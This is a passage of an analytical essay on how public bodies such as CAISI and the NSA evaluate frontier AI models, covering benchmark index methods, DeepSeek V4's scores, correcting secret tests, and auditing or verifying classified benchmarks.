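This assumes that the new test is harder by the same amount for every model. That doesn't hold for METR's results, because no single adjustment could lower GPT-4's estimate by half and raise GPT-5's by half. METR sensibly ran five models on the old tasks with both its old and new software to see how much the software mattered. GPT-4o's estimate fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, but most differences were small relative to the margins of error.

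For the longest trend, METR joined its new estimates to the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and got the same doubling time as before, about 196 days. A price statistician would have rescaled the old estimates first, but METR didn't. The GPT-4 results suggest that rescaling would have lowered the early points and made growth look faster. But an adjustment based on GPT-4 may not suit much weaker models.

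CAISI also changed its suite of nine benchmarks between its May and July 2026 reports, replacing ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, with ExploitBench, a test of hacking. It combines the results using item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. The eight shared benchmarks, along with older ones that CAISI keeps in the calculation, keep the scale roughly the same from one report to the next.

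DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 appear in both reports, and all of their scores on the shared tests match after rounding, so CAISI seems to have carried the scores over unchanged. The overall index is harder to check. In May it weighted five subjects equally, including abstract reasoning. CAISI has since removed the only abstract reasoning test without explaining why, so the index now covers four subjects. If they still count equally, each has gone from a fifth of the index to a quarter. CAISI also gave the index values as numbers in May but only as points on a chart in July, so readers can't calculate how far a model has moved.

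CAISI could have shown both versions of the index once, with and without ARC-AGI-2, for the models it had already tested. It should also say whether its calculation uses a corrected copy of Humanity's Last Exam. Wrong answers in the key probably do limited damage to the index, because a question that every model fails looks very difficult and does little to distinguish between models.

### Correcting a secret test

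Outsiders can't find errors in questions they haven't seen. FutureHouse audited Humanity's Last Exam within months of its release because the questions were public. FrontierMath's problems were nearly all private, and its large correction came a year and a half after OpenAI had announced o3's score on it. A government evaluator with a secret test therefore has to pay outside experts to check a sample of its questions each year, under a duty of secrecy. AI models can also look for errors, as they did in OpenAI's audits. The evaluator should run a downloadable model on its own machines, so that the check doesn't send the questions to a developer.

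An evaluator that finds an error can promptly announce it without describing the question. If 12 of 400 items are faulty, no model's score can change by more than 12/400, or 3 points. The gap between two models could change by as much as 6 points, if one had matched the wrong answers in the answer key and the other had given the right ones. The evaluator can publish these limits on the day it confirms the problem, along with the date when it will release corrected scores.

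If only the answer key was wrong and the evaluator has kept the models' answers, it can easily correct the scores by marking those answers again. If the question itself was faulty, the models would have to answer a new version, and some may no longer be available. In that case, the evaluator can drop the question for every model and recompute old and new scores on the remaining questions.

Corrected scores can reveal part of the answer key. Suppose the evaluator changes one answer on a 1,000-item test and a model's score rises from 61.0% to 61.1%. The developer then knows that its model's answer to that item matches the new key. If the developer saved the questions and responses that passed through its servers during the test, and can guess which question was corrected, it can find the official answer. The evaluator can make this much harder by correcting errors in batches of 20 or 30, which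 is another reason to schedule revisions once or twice a year.

Readers also need some assurance that the evaluator made only the changes it reports. Epoch reported how many problems it had corrected and removed at each level of difficulty. This didn't expose any of the problems, but readers still have to trust Epoch's account. An evaluator could also publish a separate hash for each question and its answer, adding a long random string to each pair before hashing so that nobody could find a short answer by trying all the possibilities. If it then corrected item 212 in a benchmark of 1,000, it would publish a new hash for that item, and anyone could check that the other 999 hadn't changed.

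When the evaluation body retires item 212 for good, it can publish the question, both answers and the random strings so that anyone can judge whether the correction was fair. It could do the same immediately for items it removes as faulty, since they no longer need to stay secret.

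## Can the public trust a score from a test it cannot see?

Until an evaluator retires a question, outsiders can't judge whether it was fair. Readers of official statistics are in a similar position because they can't see the survey answers behind the unemployment rate. Statistical agencies make up for this by publishing nearly everything except the answers. They print the questionnaire, explain how they drew the sample and weighted the replies, and give the formula for the final rate. An economist who distrusts the rate can point to the step that looks wrong.

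A few outsiders can see the records too. American researchers with an approved project can work on confidential census files in secure data centres after swearing the same oath of secrecy as Census Bureau staff. They may not reveal anyone's answers, but they can report if a published figure doesn't follow from the records.

### How Britain accredits a statistic

In Britain, the Office for Statistics Regulation does some of this checking on the public's behalf. It examines how a public body produces a set of figures and accredits those that meet the Code of Practice. It can't change a number or block a release, but it can suspend the accreditation, which the producer can't restore on its own.

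The employment and unemployment figures from the Labour Force Survey kept their accreditation for years while fewer and fewer households replied. The regulator suspended it only after the Office for National Statistics withdrew the figures in October 2023. The figures returned in February 2024, labelled "official statistics in development". In November 2024 the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, compared the survey with tax and other records and estimated that it was missing about 930,000 workers.

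Accreditation gave no early warning, although the falling response rate was public. Accreditation did stop the office from presenting weak figures as sound ones. The think tank could estimate the size of the error without seeing any survey forms, because other sources counted the same workers. The regulator is also not fully independent, since it and the statistics office both belong to the UK Statistics Authority and answer to the same board.

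No such regulator accredits CAISI's reports. Readers have to judge them from what CAISI discloses and from other people's measurements of the same models.

### DeepSeek V4 on nine tests

CAISI disclosed a good deal about its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026. It used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced the developer's own score on one public test, to rule out a faulty set-up. It also controlled the agent software and computing budget to make the models' results comparable. CAISI says it committed in advance to the suite of nine benchmarks in five subjects, and it describes two of the nine as held out.

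| Benchmark | Subject | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | No | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software | Yes | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Yes | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | No | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | No | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | No | 96% | 91% | 90% |
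| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | No | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | No | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | No | 99% | 94% | 96% |

In PortBench, CAISI's own coding test, a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in a different programming language, using the original program as a guide.

DeepSeek V4 came within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on six tests and trailed it by 33 to 39 points on the other three. These results don't establish that training on the public tests inflated DeepSeek V4's scores on them relative to the private ones. On four of the six close tests, every model in the table scored at least 90 percent, which leaves little room to separate strong models. The widest gap was on the hacking test, which CAISI doesn't count as held out. CAISI built that test from 285 difficult challenges on a university's training platform and estimated DeepSeek V4's score from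 only some of them.

### What a gap of 460 points means

To combine the scores, CAISI used a simple form of item response theory, which comes from educational testing. AI models take the place of pupils. Each model *i* has an ability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ* = 1/(1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Because the method estimates difficulty separately, it can compare models given different tests, if enough of the tests overlap. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale like that of chess ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, each plus or minus about 28 points.

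According to CAISI, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so a gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 percent of the time. If DeepSeek V4 solves it one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58 percent of the time. NIST's summary of the later GLM-5.2 assessment equates 400 points with a tenfold increase in the odds, which would make the multiple about 14. A tenfold increase per 400 points is a factor of √10, or about 3.16, per 200 points, which CAISI probably rounded down to 3.

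Each multiple applies to a single task, but the table gives average scores on tests that mix easy tasks with hard ones, so neither multiple seems to fit it. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds were 4.5 times DeepSeek V4's, or (0.78/0.22)/(0.44/0.56), and on several tests the ratio was much smaller. Suppose DeepSeek V4 solves 90 percent of the easy half of a test and 5 percent of the hard half, for an average of 47.5 percent. With 12.5 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve 99 percent and 40 percent, for an average of about 69 percent. Calculated from those averages, its odds are only 2.5 times DeepSeek V4's.

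A more serious limitation is that the formula gives each model a single ability score. DeepSeek V4 narrowly beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, yet Opus finished 199 points ahead, partly because of how the tests were weighted. CAISI counted each subject equally, so hacking and abstract reasoning, with one test each, mattered as much as mathematics with three. If only the nine tests counted, the three on which DeepSeek V4 did badly would carry half the weight, though the older benchmarks in the calculation may change that share. Equal weights are reasonable, but so is a suite with more mathematics and less hacking, which would have put DeepSeek V4 closer to the front.

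### Eight months or two

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. But CAISI interpreted the developer's data as showing that V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer made a more modest claim, putting itself roughly 3 to 6 months behind the leading models. It added that the model approached the level of Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in its internal tests of agents. The two sides therefore disagreed by only a few months.

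A lag of eight months is towards the high end of what others have measured, but within the range. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In a separate analysis of models with public weights, it found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

The trend in the gap is more doubtful than its size. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reads CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, but notes that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one. UK AISI looked only at hacking and found the gap narrowing. It put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. CAISI (2026) itself found GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable as a model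 from the previous December, which implies a lag of six months.

### An American agency ranks American models first

The Decoder also writes that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, and it found that American models performed best. Some of the widest gaps were on tests that outsiders can't run.

Pre-commitment addresses one version of this suspicion. If CAISI fixed its suite before it saw any results, it could not have run twenty tests and reported the nine that were worst for DeepSeek V4. But CAISI gives no date for the commitment and points to no public record of it, so readers have to take its word. The commitment also leaves open how CAISI chose the suite, when its staff must have known roughly where American models were strong. Nor did the commitment cover how CAISI presented the results. The report's full table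 gives all nine, but one chart shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek had published beside a group "on which DeepSeek V4 lags", which CAISI could only have picked out after seeing the scores.

Outsiders can still check part of the finding. Only PortBench depends wholly on CAISI. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, owns the ARC-AGI-2 questions and publishes its own scores, and people outside CAISI wrote the hacking challenges. Without PortBench, DeepSeek V4 would still trail by more than 30 points in two subjects. CAISI also reported a result that an agency that only wanted to flatter American companies could have left out: DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests.

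CAISI calls the ARC-AGI-2 questions uncontaminated, but it also explains that "semi-private" means some third parties may have seen them. As with any secret test of closed models, that exposure seems more likely to have helped the American developers than DeepSeek.

PortBench's scores of 44 and 78 percent are also harder to interpret than they look. NIST's guidance on statistics distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of items from its accuracy on all the similar items that someone might have written. Readers care mostly about accuracy on all similar items, but to judge it they would need to know how CAISI chose the programs in PortBench. In May, CAISI promised to provide a full description later.

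### The NSA's classified threshold

Readers have neither a table nor a formula for the benchmark under Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, to build the benchmark and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", in consultation with NIST and others.

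The next sentence of the order gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model crosses it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that one official would then write and apply the standard. The director must consult CISA, two White House officials and the War Department, but is not required to consult NIST.

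The order also called for a voluntary framework by 1 August for how developers submit models and which "trusted partners" get early access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model, so the framework's terms matter to companies.

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not say what was in it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked about this, an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

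Most of what the public knows came from leaks the next day. Sources told Axios that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models such as DeepSeek V4. A mix of officials carries out each review. While the government holds a model, it must keep detailed logs of who uses it.

Official disclosure has added little. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes as almost entirely blacked out apart from the names of some officials. Semafor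 reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and the right also asked for publication. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

### What secrecy protects

The government has good reasons to hide the test itself. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) is otherwise critical, but accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A realistic hacking test might also contain flaws in software that people still use, so publishing it would give attackers a set of tools. Hiding the threshold also makes it harder for a developer to aim just below it.

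None of this explains why the public can't know how often the government tests the test, or whether a company can appeal. In Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, the distinction is between openness about items and openness about procedures. Procedures include who governs the benchmark, how it works, what qualifications its writers have and how they check for contamination. Let *B* be a benchmark's validity, meaning how well its scores reflect real ability. From one period to the next,

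*B*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*B*ₜ + *A*,

where *δ* is now the share of validity that the benchmark loses and *A* is what its keepers restore by writing new items and fixing old ones. Publishing live items raises *δ*, because developers can train on them. Publishing procedures raises *A*, because outsiders can hold the keepers to account. Suppose a benchmark loses a fifth of its validity each year and its keepers restore 20 points. It settles at 20/0.2, or 100. If publishing the items raised the loss to a half, it would settle at 40.

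Esposito and Zhang's equation clarifies their argument but is not evidence for it, because their assumptions already imply that openness helps in one case and hurts in the other. The equation also makes open procedures look safer than they are. Esposito and Zhang count a developer's optimising for a test's format or scoring rule as exposure, yet in their equations only publishing items increases exposure. A detailed description of the procedure can also reveal the format, and knowing the format was enough for Texas teachers to raise scores on new questions.

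Still, the distinction separates the two American cases well. CAISI hid PortBench's items but published its formula, weights and computing budgets. According to NIST, CAISI's successor is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people with a task. Under the executive order, the government has hidden the items and nearly all the procedure. It could at least publish who signs each decision, how many models it has assessed and how often it replaces the items. American intelligence agencies have disclosed their total budget every year since 2007 without saying how they divide it.

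### Research centres as inspectors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using outside assessors who can keep secrets. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models, and government officials would still make the final decision. The centres already have secure buildings and staff who know the subject, and because their contracts restrict outside work, they don't depend on AI developers for money.

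Nuclear weapons design offers a precedent for checking work the public cannot see. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design American warheads, review each other's classified work, so experts at each can catch the other's mistakes.

The proposal would be good at catching technical errors but would do less about political pressure, since the centres already work for the agencies whose benchmark they would be checking. Hickok complains that the order doesn't provide for an unclassified summary to Congress or a role for Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office. The two ideas would work well together, because the research centres could examine the items and the auditors could report to Congress on whether the agencies had listened.

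### Four ways to check a secret test

Inspection is the only one of the four main checks that lets someone outside the evaluator read the live questions.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Could it work for a classified test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors read the items | Wrong answers, a slanted choice of subjects | Anything the auditors dare not report | Yes, with security clearances |
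| The evaluator publishes retired items | Unfair questions behind past scores | Faults in the items still in use | Only once the items are harmless |
| The evaluator publishes a hash beforehand | Later changes to the test | Faults that were there from the start | Yes |
| A second country's institute repeats the test | One institute's errors and bias | Bias that both countries share | Perhaps, with a close ally |

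Auditors don't have to read every item. If a tenth of the items are faulty, a random sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of containing at least one faulty item. But the auditors have to draw the sample themselves, or the evaluator could show them only its best items.

The same applies to retired items. Suppose CAISI had a private test of 200 pass-or-fail tasks and published 50 of them, chosen at random. Outsiders could run both models on those 50. If the true pass rates were 44 and 78 percent, the standard error of the gap would be √(0.44 × 0.56/50 + 0.78 × 0.22/50), or about 9 percentage points. That is precise enough to confirm that the models differ, but not to distinguish a gap of 34 points from one of 25. CAISI would also have to publish the tasks soon, because although DeepSeek V4's weights will stay available, OpenAI can withdraw GPT-5.5 at any time, and outsiders could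 then no longer test it.

A hash would suit the NSA as well as CAISI, because it keeps the test's contents secret. Years later, an inspector with clearance or a judge hearing a company's complaint could confirm that the archived test is the one the agency used. If CAISI had published a hash of its list of benchmarks in March 2026, readers could have verified its claim of pre-commitment.

Repetition by another country's institute comes closest to what the Resolution Foundation did with the Labour Force Survey, because it doesn't rely on the first institute's records. According to NIST, the joint British and American report on Kimi K3 gave one set of preliminary results from a small number of tests. It wasn't this kind of repetition, since a fault in a test would have misled both institutes. Their separate findings on GLM-5.2 are better evidence. The British estimate of four to seven months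 is close to the American one of about six, although the British estimate covers only hacking and the American one covers several subjects.

Britain is an American ally, has AI companies of its own, and needs American developers' permission to test their closed models, so its agreement with an American score might not persuade a Chinese reader. An institute in a country with less at stake, such as Singapore, might be more convincing. Even Britain might not be able to repeat the test on the classified benchmark, because the White House hasn't said whether any foreign government can be a trusted partner.
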